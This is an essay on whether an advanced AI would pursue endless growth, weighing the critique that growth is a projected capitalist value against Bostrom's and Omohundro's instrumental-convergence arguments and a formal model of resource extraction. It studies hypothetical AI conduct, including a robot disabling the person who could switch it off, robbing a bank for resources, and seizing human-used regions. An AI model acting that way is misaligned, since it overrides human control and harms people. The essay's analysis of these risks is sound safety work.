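# Would an advanced AI pursue endless economic growth, or see it as a human assumption?

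## What growth, goals and rationality mean in this dispute

Forecasts of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a machine that keeps gathering energy, materials and computing power and never has enough. Critics reply that endless growth is a human value, or more narrowly a capitalist one, that the forecasters have projected onto the machine. They say logic does not require a machine to share it. Some go further and expect a rational mind to reject endless growth as unsustainable.

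The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, wrote that when technologists imagine superintelligence (a machine that outstrips people at nearly every mental task), they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Chiang thinks their fear is sincere but doubts the threat. The ecological economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis but are alarmed by it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that a society whose economic goal is endless growth would train its AI to pursue endless growth as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues instead that almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to gather resources, whichever culture built it. Others emphasize competition, which rewards whoever expands, regardless of what anyone involved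 wants.

A good deal of this disagreement is about words. "Growth" covers at least three different things, and "rational" covers at least two.

### Three things people call growth

Economic growth usually means a rise over time in the value of the goods and services that people produce. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP). Tim Callen's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, *Gross Domestic Product*, defines it as the monetary value of the final goods and services produced in a country over a given period. "Real" GDP removes the effect of price changes. GDP includes a loaf that a baker sells but not the same loaf made for the baker's family. IZA World of Labor, an economics reference site, points out that GDP can even rise after a war or natural disaster, because GDP does not subtract the lost property.

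The ecological economist Herman Daly (2002), in *Sustainable Development*, describes throughput as the physical flow from nature's sources, through the economy, and back to nature's sinks. For example, ore, oil and timber enter the economy and leave it as scrap, ash and waste heat. Throughput is measured in tonnes and joules, while GDP is measured in dollars. Daly uses "growth" only for a rise in throughput, and "development" for getting more benefit out of each unit of it. Daly's claim that growth must stop is therefore about throughput. The claim that GDP must stop growing is different and more contestable.

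Resource acquisition means that a single agent gains energy, matter, money or computing power, whether the economy around it grows, shrinks or stays the same size. An AI that buys an existing data centre gains a lot of computing power, but the sale adds almost nothing to GDP beyond the lawyers' and brokers' fees. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI systems might take over the world before GDP accelerates at all. If that is possible, GDP is a poor measure of how much one agent has gained.

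An argument about one of these things often fails when applied to another. For example, the physicist Tom Murphy, writing in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, observes that few people would dispute limits to physical growth, but that most think the economy escapes them through decoupling, meaning growth in GDP without matching growth in throughput or environmental damage. They expect this to come from efficiency gains, new technology and a shift towards services. Murphy thinks decoupling has limits too. He may well be right, but that claim needs evidence beyond the argument for physical limits.

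One argument that O'Neill and colleagues list against GDP as a goal is that extra income does little for human wellbeing once people's needs are met. This is a reason for people to want less growth, but it has no bearing on a machine that acquires processors only to calculate the digits of pi. Conversely, even if an advanced AI were certain to seize every power station it could reach, it would not necessarily be pursuing economic growth. GDP counts what final users buy, so an agent that diverted the world's electricity to its own calculations could send GDP towards zero while its own holdings grew rapidly.

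### What 2% a year does

Growth at a steady percentage is exponential, because each year's increase is a fixed share of a growing total. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year adds 2 in the first year, 2.04 in the second and about 14 in the hundredth. It doubles after $T$ years, where $(1.02)^T = 2$, so $T = \ln 2 / \ln 1.02$, or about 35 years. After a century it reaches 724, while an economy that added a flat 2 each year would reach only 300.

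Economists shorten the calculation to a rule of thumb, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time in years. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70* derives the rule in the same way. The doubling time is 70 years at 1% growth and about 23 years at 3%. Over a century, 1% growth multiplies the economy by 2.7 and 3% multiplies it by 19. Over a thousand years, 2% growth multiplies it by roughly 400 million.

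The 2% figure is reasonable for rich countries. Holden Karnofsky checked it against American data in *This Can't Go On* and found annualised real growth of 2.5% from 2000 to 2020 and about 2% over the last five of those years. The world as a whole grows faster because poorer countries are catching up. But steady growth is recent. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) show that output per person in industrialised countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for about two centuries, while the world's growth rate has risen over longer stretches. They write that near-constant exponential growth "is not a fact of nature". Projecting 2% growth forever therefore extends a pattern from one period of history.

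Endless growth also need not be exponential. Bostrom describes an agent that spreads through space in all directions, and notes that the speed of light would limit it to polynomial growth. In a simplified case where resources are spread evenly through space and the frontier moves outward at a constant speed, the agent's holdings would rise with the cube of the time elapsed. Their yearly growth rate would be 3 divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 2% in year 150 and 0.2% in year 1,500. The agent would keep acquiring resources while its percentage growth fell towards zero, so the arithmetic that makes 2% growth forever look absurd does not by itself rule out an agent that always wants more.

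### Final goals, instrumental goals and rational choice

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which many people aim to do in order to stay out of trouble.

Expansion can be a goal in itself or a means to another goal. A founder may want to own the biggest company in the world for no further reason, while a hospital director may want more buildings in order to treat more patients. For years the two would behave in much the same way. But once the hospital's waiting list was empty and extra resources were no longer useful for treating patients, the director would have no reason to keep building, while the founder would still want to expand.

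In this dispute, rationality is a standard for choosing means. The philosopher Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, calls people instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking should stop buying cigarettes. Since real choices involve uncertainty, decision theorists add a rule for weighing risks. They multiply the value of each possible outcome (its utility) by its probability and add the results to get the option's expected utility. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

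Suppose an AI runs a solar farm that yields 10 units of energy a year and could try to build a second one. The project has a 60% chance of raising the yield to 30 units and a 40% chance of cutting it to 5. If the AI values energy in proportion to its amount, the project is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20, compared with 10 for leaving things alone, so the AI should build. If the AI instead cares only about keeping a lighthouse lit, which takes 8 units a year, we can score a lit lighthouse as 1 and a dark one as 0. Leaving things alone is then worth 1 and the project is worth 0.6, so the AI should not build.

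Both machines are rational by the standard of orthodox decision theory, but only one expands. They differ in their utility functions, which the theory takes as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the approach as "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of decision theory, likewise explains that expected utility theory prescribes no particular ends and only rules out certain combinations of them. An agent can't rationally prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but it can rationally want to cover a continent in solar panels.

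Calling endless growth irrational can be a criticism of means or of ends. Daly's criticism is about means. In textbook economics, a firm expands until the cost of one more unit equals its benefit, which Daly calls the "when to stop" rule. Economists apply no such rule to the economy as a whole, so a country may keep expanding its throughput after the costs exceed the benefits, which Daly calls uneconomic growth. The orthodox account of rationality allows this criticism, because people who want better lives but pursue growth that costs more than it benefits them are failing by their own standards. But the criticism doesn't apply to an agent that values throughput itself.

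Some philosophers think the orthodox account is incomplete. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle depends on other norms. Unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, she holds, nothing requires us to take the means to them. If Korsgaard is right, final goals can themselves be rational or irrational, which leaves room for the idea that a fully rational mind would reject endless growth. That idea would still need an argument that endless growth is an irrational goal.

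Bostrom avoids that debate by writing about intelligence instead of rationality. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and a superb planner with strange aims can have large effects on the world.

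The thesis has caveats, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, it covers only which agents are possible, not which ones engineers will build or how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal. It is therefore weaker support for either camp than one might expect. Bostrom concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would give up "material acquisitiveness", as people imagine a sage would. The same reasoning rules out assuming that it would value growth.

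### Four questions in place of one

Once goals and means are apart, "would an advanced AI pursue endless growth?" becomes four questions:

1. Would growth be the AI's final goal? This depends on what its developers try to build in, and on whether they succeed.
2. Would growth be an instrumental goal, useful for whatever else the AI wanted? This depends on the structure of its goals and on what more resources would cost it.
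3. Would growth be a habit, picked up from human writing and from the way developers train and reward the system? Here one can look at how existing systems behave.
4. Would competition force growth on AI systems, or on the firms and states that run them, even if none of them valued it?

Bostrom names three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, based on its designers' intentions, what it inherits from humans, and the reasons that most goals have in common. These correspond to the first three questions, though the match on inheritance is loose because Bostrom had in mind a digital copy of a human brain, whereas today's language models learn from human text. Competition needs separate treatment because it works on populations. If some owners reinvest everything their systems earn and others spend it, the reinvestors will come to hold most of the economy, even if no one wanted that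 result.

The charge that growth is a capitalist value mainly concerns final goals and habits. Even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't answer whether growth would be useful to an AI or whether competition would push it to grow. Any one of the four routes could be enough to produce an AI that keeps expanding, so anyone who confidently forecasts that AI won't do so has to rule out all four.

The answer matters for catastrophic risk because an agent that expands without limit competes with humans for land, energy and matter, even if it isn't hostile. People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and an expanding agent could put the same land and sunlight to other uses. An AI that wanted a fixed amount could leave the rest to people, but one that always had a use for more would also have a use for whatever people had kept. Bostrom writes that human beings might be threats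 to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". O'Neill and colleagues, who share little of Bostrom's framework, also fear that a superintelligence bent on growth would see people as material for its own expansion.

But they trace the danger to different sources, so the remedies differ. O'Neill and colleagues want developers to train AI on the idea of enough, within an economy that no longer aims for growth. That plan is sensible if machines would learn the drive for growth from us. If the drive comes instead from the usefulness of resources, an AI built in a society that had renounced growth could still acquire it, unless its builders had also ensured that more resources would not help it achieve its goals.

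## The view that growth-seeking AI is capitalism projected onto machines

### The strawberry machine and the start-up

Chiang's essay starts from an example that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave to Vanity Fair in 2017. An AI that picks strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually concludes that it could maximise its output by destroying civilisation and turning the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Human extinction would be a side effect, since nobody told the AI to harm people and it bears them no ill will.

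Chiang writes that most people find this absurd. He suggests that a surprising number of technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that behave this way. In his account, tech start-ups pursue their goals with little thought for the damage, and aim to grow exponentially until their competitors are gone and they have a monopoly. One of his examples is Uber. To get more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also sees a likeness in the lack of outside control. Governments left the internet almost entirely unregulated, and forecasters insist that the idea of an off switch doesn't apply to a superintelligence.

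He thinks the likeness reveals more about the forecasters than about machines. He argues that superintelligence is such a vague notion that one could just as well imagine a genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends its time on theorems too abstract for people to understand. In his view, technologists imagine a ruthless monopolist because they can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. Musk and Bill Gates, he says, assume the machine will stop at nothing because that is how they built their own companies.

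The essay's other main idea is insight, a term Chiang takes from psychology, where it means recognising one's own condition. The strawberry AI can solve problems that no human could, yet it never considers whether its current course is a good idea, which almost every adult has done at some point. Chiang considers this ability the best test of human-level cognition, so he thinks the AI lacks something that a real superintelligence would have. Corporations also lack insight. Their managers probably have it as individuals, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it at work and learn to let the market decide what "good" means.

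Chiang claims that large companies behave like the machines in the forecasts, and that fears of such machines don't reflect a real threat. Most of his evidence supports the first claim. For the second, he has the point about insight and the argument from vagueness. The argument from vagueness is weak because if a superintelligence could take almost any form, some of those forms would be dangerous, and we have no assurance that ours would be safe. Bostrom had also argued five years earlier that the forms are not equally likely, because most goals give an agent a use for resources, and Chiang doesn't address that argument. His main concern was always the companies. In a later interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will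 use it.

### Companies as slow machines

In the same month as Chiang's essay, the science fiction writer Charles Stross took the comparison further in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 the British government let anyone register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A company is legally a person, has goals, and can replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive.

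Stross distinguishes a company's overt goal, such as brewing beer, building electric cars or selling life insurance, from its implicit goal, which is revenue. Every company shares the implicit goal, because one that makes no money goes bust or gets bought by a bigger one. He compares this to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. His longest example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. These firms lobbied for laws and town plans that suited cars, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. Stross calls Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror blind". Boing Boing (2017), reporting on the talk, said that tech leaders are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally command.

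But the comparison doesn't fit the projection charge very well. On Stross's own account, a brewer chases revenue because it needs revenue to brew, so even a founder who cared only about beer would have to pursue it. Revenue is therefore an instrumental goal, and bankruptcy removes the firms that neglect it. Bostrom and the writers on competition say these same mechanisms would push an AI to expand. If companies with very different purposes all end up seeking money, machines with very different purposes might do so as well, and the technologists who fear this would be generalising from a real pattern.

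Stross also describes how regulation restrains companies. Seat belts, and earlier even brakes on all four wheels, were optional extras for decades, and cars became safer because governments required it. He worries that regulation works badly when industries capture their regulators, and that software changes too fast for the law. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, for instance, took effect in 2011, about fifteen years after it would have been useful. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that societies have long used laws to correct the aims of "super-human" entities such as corporations and governments, and that engineers will find machines easier to correct because they can edit a machine's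 objective directly. He added that the laws occasionally fail, and that he considers those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

How much we can learn about AI from companies depends on how similar the two are. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense, as strong examples of collective intelligence. A company still relies on human brains and is slowed by meetings, and its staff can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. If companies are hard to restrain despite these limits, that's a reason to worry more about machines that lack them.

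### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker also accuses forecasters of projection, but he thinks they are projecting biology. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as writing that dystopias about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans got their goals from natural selection, an inherently competitive process, so in our species reasoning comes with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker argues that a designed system need not have these goals. It could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for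 people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made the same argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), supporting it with a comparison of species. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI did not evolve, so it had no need to develop a survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

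If the drive comes from evolution, it is older than capitalism, and a change of economic system wouldn't remove it from people. Chiang blames a culture that is a few centuries old at most. The two accounts agree only that the drive is peculiar to humans. The argument from evolution also doesn't rule out a machine that pursues growth because its owners chose that goal, as many would.

Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since his argument depends only on resources being useful, not on an instinct to dominate. In the 2019 exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point against LeCun and Zador. He described a simple mathematical model of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it emotions or a survival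 instinct.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in staying on ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Zador objected that attacking humans is a poor plan for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because humans would retaliate. Both replies have some force, but neither addresses the article's claim that AI would lack the drive because it did not evolve. LeCun was now saying that competent engineers would keep the drive in check, which could be true but is a forecast about engineers and the firms that employ them.

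Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the same errand to make the opposite point. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she observes that a person who goes to fetch coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. She thinks people who expect an intelligent agent to do so misunderstand intelligence. To explain where that expectation came from, she recommends a different article by Chiang, in The New Yorker, which likens the single-minded AI to a big corporation. Her coffee example is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence always leads to hoarding. It is less useful for judging an agent with a large, open-ended goal, because fetching coffee is a small, finite job and the person doing it cares about many other things.

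### Whether the origin of a belief matters

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts much of Chiang's comparison. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. A superintelligence could be another process that optimises strongly for something other than what people care about, so it would resemble a corporation in some ways. But Alexander objects to treating this resemblance as evidence that the machines are imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he points out, and nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. If anything, a shared mechanism makes the machine more believable, since the mechanism already works somewhere.

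Alexander is also wary of diagnosing projection. If a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then be shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them. One can tell such a story about any belief, and Alexander makes up several, including one in which physicists, whose departments absorb the money that should go to the humanities, dream up black holes. He also notes that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming and that Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment, but neither fact changes how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

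Alexander disputes Chiang's history as well. He credits the original theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and says the tech industry took an interest later. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) gives a more mixed account in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. He traces the visions of limitless energy and resources to analytic philosophy and to science fiction, some of it from the 1930s to the 1960s. But he also describes a small, like-minded community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, that developed these ideas through debate and went on to found OpenAI and Anthropic. So start-up culture probably didn't invent the idea of a growth-seeking machine, though people close to that culture did a lot to develop and spread it.

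Even so, Alexander is a little too dismissive. The origin of a belief matters when the belief rests on intuition. Someone might find it obvious that a superintelligence would expand, but be unable to say why. If they learn that people in their position would find this obvious whether or not it was true, they have reason to be less sure. This objection doesn't work against an argument with stated premises, like Bostrom's or Russell's, because anyone can check the premises without knowing anything about their author.

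Alexander's reply contains little argument that an AI would expand. When a blog reader pointed this out, he answered that he would respond on the substance if Chiang made a substantive argument, and linked to an introduction to the subject that he had written earlier. He was not defending markets either. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an automated economy that works like a strategy game in which players mine resources, use them to conquer territory and then mine more resources there, forever.

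### From projecting growth to teaching it

Chiang says that technologists project their own values onto an imaginary machine, and O'Neill and colleagues say that a growth-oriented economy would build those values into real AI. If both are right, the forecasters' fear is well founded because the people who imagine a growth-seeking AI belong to the same culture that is building AI, a connection Chiang overlooked. Salvador Pueyo had raised a similar worry in a 2018 thought experiment about superintelligence under neoliberalism.

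"Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this is partly an economic problem, because developers can hardly align a machine with human wellbeing in an economy that isn't aligned with it. Competition and the pursuit of profit push them towards speed and away from safety. Some also hold an explicit ideology of growth. O'Neill and colleagues cite effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement. Some of its supporters want intelligence and energy use to increase each other without limit.

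Their main alternative is satisficing, which they define more strictly than "good enough". A satisficing system must meet several thresholds at once, and a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. They take the thresholds from economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with two rings. The inner ring marks what people need, such as health, education and energy, and the outer ring marks the pressure the planet can bear. A good economy stays between the two.

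Suppose an AI has to choose between two plans. One raises GDP by 10% but drains a region's rivers, while the other raises GDP by 1% and meets every threshold. An AI told to maximise GDP would choose the first plan, and one told to get everyone into the Doughnut would choose the second. It is harder to say whether a satisficing AI would stop expanding, because it might still seek more resources to make sure it stays above its thresholds.

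O'Neill and colleagues also propose policies that don't depend on what the AI values. Governments could cap the energy that data centres use, set budgets for computing power and tax environmental damage. Developers could favour specialised tools over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. The leading AI companies could become collectively owned not-for-profits, or governments could build advanced AI jointly in a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The caps and specialised tools would help even if an AI sought to expand because resources are useful to it, as long as it couldn't get around them.

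Changing who owns the companies looks less reliable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders didn't trust commercial interests with the technology. Farrell recounts how the cost of training larger models then drew in commercial backers. When sceptics on the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, he returned with Microsoft's support and they lost their seats. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that this happens to nonprofits in a growth economy. If so, the proposal depends on changing the whole economy first, which would take far longer than changing a company's charter.

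The data in O'Neill and colleagues' paper concern the growth of the AI industry and its possible effects on society, and don't test whether an AI trained in a growth economy comes to value growth. They calculate how fast various measures of AI are growing and find, for example, that the computing power used to train the leading models doubled about every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. They plot five scenarios for world GDP, ranging from modest growth to human extinction. They also compare 417 occupations and find that recent AI threatens satisfying jobs as much as dull ones. Finally, they draw a Doughnut for a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education but worsens inequality, water use and climate change.

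That claim therefore rests on an argument that doesn't explain how an economy's goal would become a machine's. Developers train language models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then reward them for answers that people prefer or for completing tasks, not for raising GDP. A growth goal would have to enter through the text, the rewards or customers' instructions, and O'Neill and colleagues don't trace any of these routes. They say a paperclip-style disaster is "harder to imagine" from an AI tasked with getting humanity into the Doughnut than from one tasked with maximising GDP. This is plausible, but it compares two instructions without showing that people in a growth economy would tell an AI to maximise GDP.

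The best real example of the mechanism comes from the 2019 exchange. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as an example of a company under commercial pressure putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. The case shows that a firm's pursuit of revenue can shape what its machines optimise, though Facebook changed the objective once problems appeared. The system also optimised for clicks, which were good for the company's revenue, rather than for growth itself.

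A direct test of the inheritance claim would compare AI systems built in a growth economy with systems built in a post-growth one. Nobody can run that test, because no post-growth economy has built an advanced AI. Researchers could run a smaller test, such as training similar models on texts with different attitudes to growth and comparing how the models allocate resources.

### Inheriting the assumption or seeing through it

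These writers predict different behaviour from the AI, though so far they seem to be on the same side. O'Neill and colleagues expect it to absorb the growth assumption from the society that trains it. Stross gives this some support, saying that AI systems tend to take on the prejudices of their programmers or their training data. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to produce racist and sexist messages within days of its release. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and treats behaviour that people call misalignment as a feature of human exchange, which language models necessarily learn and reproduce.

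At the end of his essay, Chiang says that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own or anyone else's best interests. Pinker makes a similar argument. He finds it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements yet foolish enough to wreck the world through a misunderstanding, because intelligence includes choosing well between conflicting goals and understanding what people mean.

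If AI inherits the assumption that growth should be endless, making it more capable makes the problem worse, and reform has to come before advanced AI. If a clever enough AI instead recognizes and rejects the assumption, greater capability is itself a safeguard. One could look for evidence by comparing weaker and stronger models trained on similar material. If Chiang is right, interest in endless growth should fade as models become more capable, while the inheritance view gives no reason to expect that.

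Chiang's own account of corporations counts against his prediction. He says the people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism trains them not to use it. If that can happen to humans, who have many other values, it could happen to a machine that the same companies build, own and reward. Alexander similarly argues that everyone who works at Facebook knows people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

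People who have a wake-up call about their work usually notice that it is harming something else they value, such as their health or their children. An AI that values only strawberries has nothing else to protect, so it could fully understand that humans hate the plan and still see no reason to stop. Pinker's remark about conflicting goals has the same gap, since it applies only to a machine with more than one goal. The remark is also hard to reconcile with his claim, earlier in the same article, that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, becoming smarter can't by itself give a machine a reason to want less.

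An AI could recognize the pursuit of growth as a human assumption if it also cared about things that endless growth would destroy. It would most likely get such concerns from human writing, which contains company growth plans but also Daly's criticism of them and Chiang's essay. Chiang's prediction therefore requires AI to inherit some human values, and the outcome depends on which of our conflicting values it picks up and how much weight its training gives to each.

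## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

An AI might gather resources without picking up any human attitude to growth, because most goals are easier to achieve with more energy, matter, money or computing power. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including resource acquisition. The claim is about acquiring resources rather than increasing GDP.

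### A robot that only wants to win at chess

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument before Bostrom, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He warned that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless their designers took care to prevent it. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, because it suggests an urge that the machine struggles to resist, while both men mean something closer to a calculation.

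Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this view with a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against theft, so it would treat robbing a bank as another way to get money. It would also rather have resources early, since it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Most of the matter and energy it could use is in space, so it has a reason to explore space.

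The same reasoning leads the robot to use resources efficiently. Developing a better search algorithm takes resources once, then saves computing power for as long as the robot runs. Omohundro expects such systems to get as much as they can from every joule and atom, and to divide their resources so that the last unit given to each use contributes equally. That resembles the "when to stop" rule that Daly finds in textbook economics, but it governs only how the robot divides what it has and gives it no reason to stop acquiring more. If anything, efficiency makes each further joule more useful, because the robot can get more chess out of it.

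The example depends heavily on the robot wanting to win "as many games as possible", so that it never finishes, and caring about nothing except chess. A robot that wanted to win one game next Tuesday would have much less use for a bank's money. Even the original robot would have to consider the police, since it couldn't win games if it were locked up. Omohundro treats the drives as defaults that people can change. He suggests that criminal systems might agree to "rehabilitation", accepting law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment, and he wants designers to build in cooperative goals and governments to provide laws and enforcement.

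### Why a modest level might not be enough

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop at a modest level of resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual world. He does concede a point that Chiang and Pinker might welcome, which is that it would lack most of the human motives for acquiring more. In his account, people usually seek well beyond what they need biologically, partly for comfort but largely for status, mates, friends and influence. Only some want more for altruistic or expensive projects unrelated to their social standing.

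One of Bostrom's reasons is that the value of resources depends on what an agent's technology lets it do with them. A person who owns a hundred houses has little use for another, but an agent with mature technology could turn the same bricks and land into almost anything. It could build computers to run its mind faster or for longer, create living beings or simulated civilisations, or add backup systems and defences. He thinks such projects could easily use far more than one planet's resources.

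Some of these uses support the argument better than others. An agent would want simulated civilisations only if it valued them or had some further purpose for them. Extra thinking time, backups and defences help with nearly any goal, so the claim that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources depends mostly on them.

Bostrom's other main reason is that expansion could come to require very little of an agent's existing resources. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. If each probe made two more, there would be about a billion in the thirtieth generation, and the agent would have built only the first. Even a slight benefit could then justify expanding. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use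 the surplus to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. He thinks the harvesting might continue indefinitely, even if the returns declined steeply, because expansion would require fewer and fewer resources.

His most extreme case, in a footnote, is an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has made exactly 32 and that they all meet the specification, so it could use extra resources to check them repeatedly.

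Suppose the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to an undetected fault, and each check finds and fixes nine-tenths of the remaining faults. The first check raises its expected utility by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and the $n$th by $9 \times 10^{-(n+3)}$. The gains shrink tenfold with each check but never reach zero. If checking doesn't require the agent to give up anything it cares about, and no other action has higher expected utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring the means to check.

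If the agent also has a slight reason to leave things alone, so that each check must add more than one billionth of the value of success to be worth running, it stops after six checks instead of expanding without end. The sixth check adds nine billionths of that value, but the seventh adds less than one billionth.

Bostrom includes this condition, writing that the agent could keep acquiring resources "if there were no relevant cost". This is more plausible than it sounds for a machine with a single goal, which wouldn't count using up energy or inconveniencing people as a cost. But expansion can also endanger the goal. For example, self-copying probes might malfunction and dismantle the paperclips, in which case the agent would do better not to expand.

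Bostrom states other exceptions in the main text. An agent without the technology to expand easily may find that investing in more resources isn't worth it, and no agent today has that technology. If other agents have already claimed the accessible resources of the cosmos, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. An agent that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that Bostrom says nobody fully understands yet. He draws his boldest conclusion about a "singleton", an agent that faces no significant opposition and can decide policy for the whole world alone.

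Bostrom says that even a singleton might not develop some technologies, because it might have no use for them, discount the future heavily, have made a binding promise, or have a final goal that requires it to abstain. If these reasons justify not developing probes, they also justify not expanding. For example, an AI that valued leaving other planets untouched would not expand, even if it were as intelligent as AIs that did.

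### A model of regions and resources

The philosophical argument does not specify exactly when an agent would take resources from places it has no interest in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Resources determine which actions are available, and some actions produce new resources. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region and picks the strategy that leads to the highest total utility at the end.

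One of their central ideas is the "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may take resources to start but gives the agent back at least as much as it put in and yields something new along the way. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it.

Suppose nothing in a region affects the agent's utility. Let $u$ be the highest total utility it can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from that region, and let $U$ be the total utility it can achieve with the proceeds of a cheap lunch there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if $U > u$, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. They extend the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth $\Delta$ to the agent, every optimal strategy still extracts resources when $U > u + \Delta$.

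Suppose humans live in the region, and its state can change the agent's utility by at most 5 units. The agent can get 100 units elsewhere without using our resources. If using them would raise that to 103, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the gain is smaller than 5. If using them would raise it to 120, the agent is certain to take some of them.

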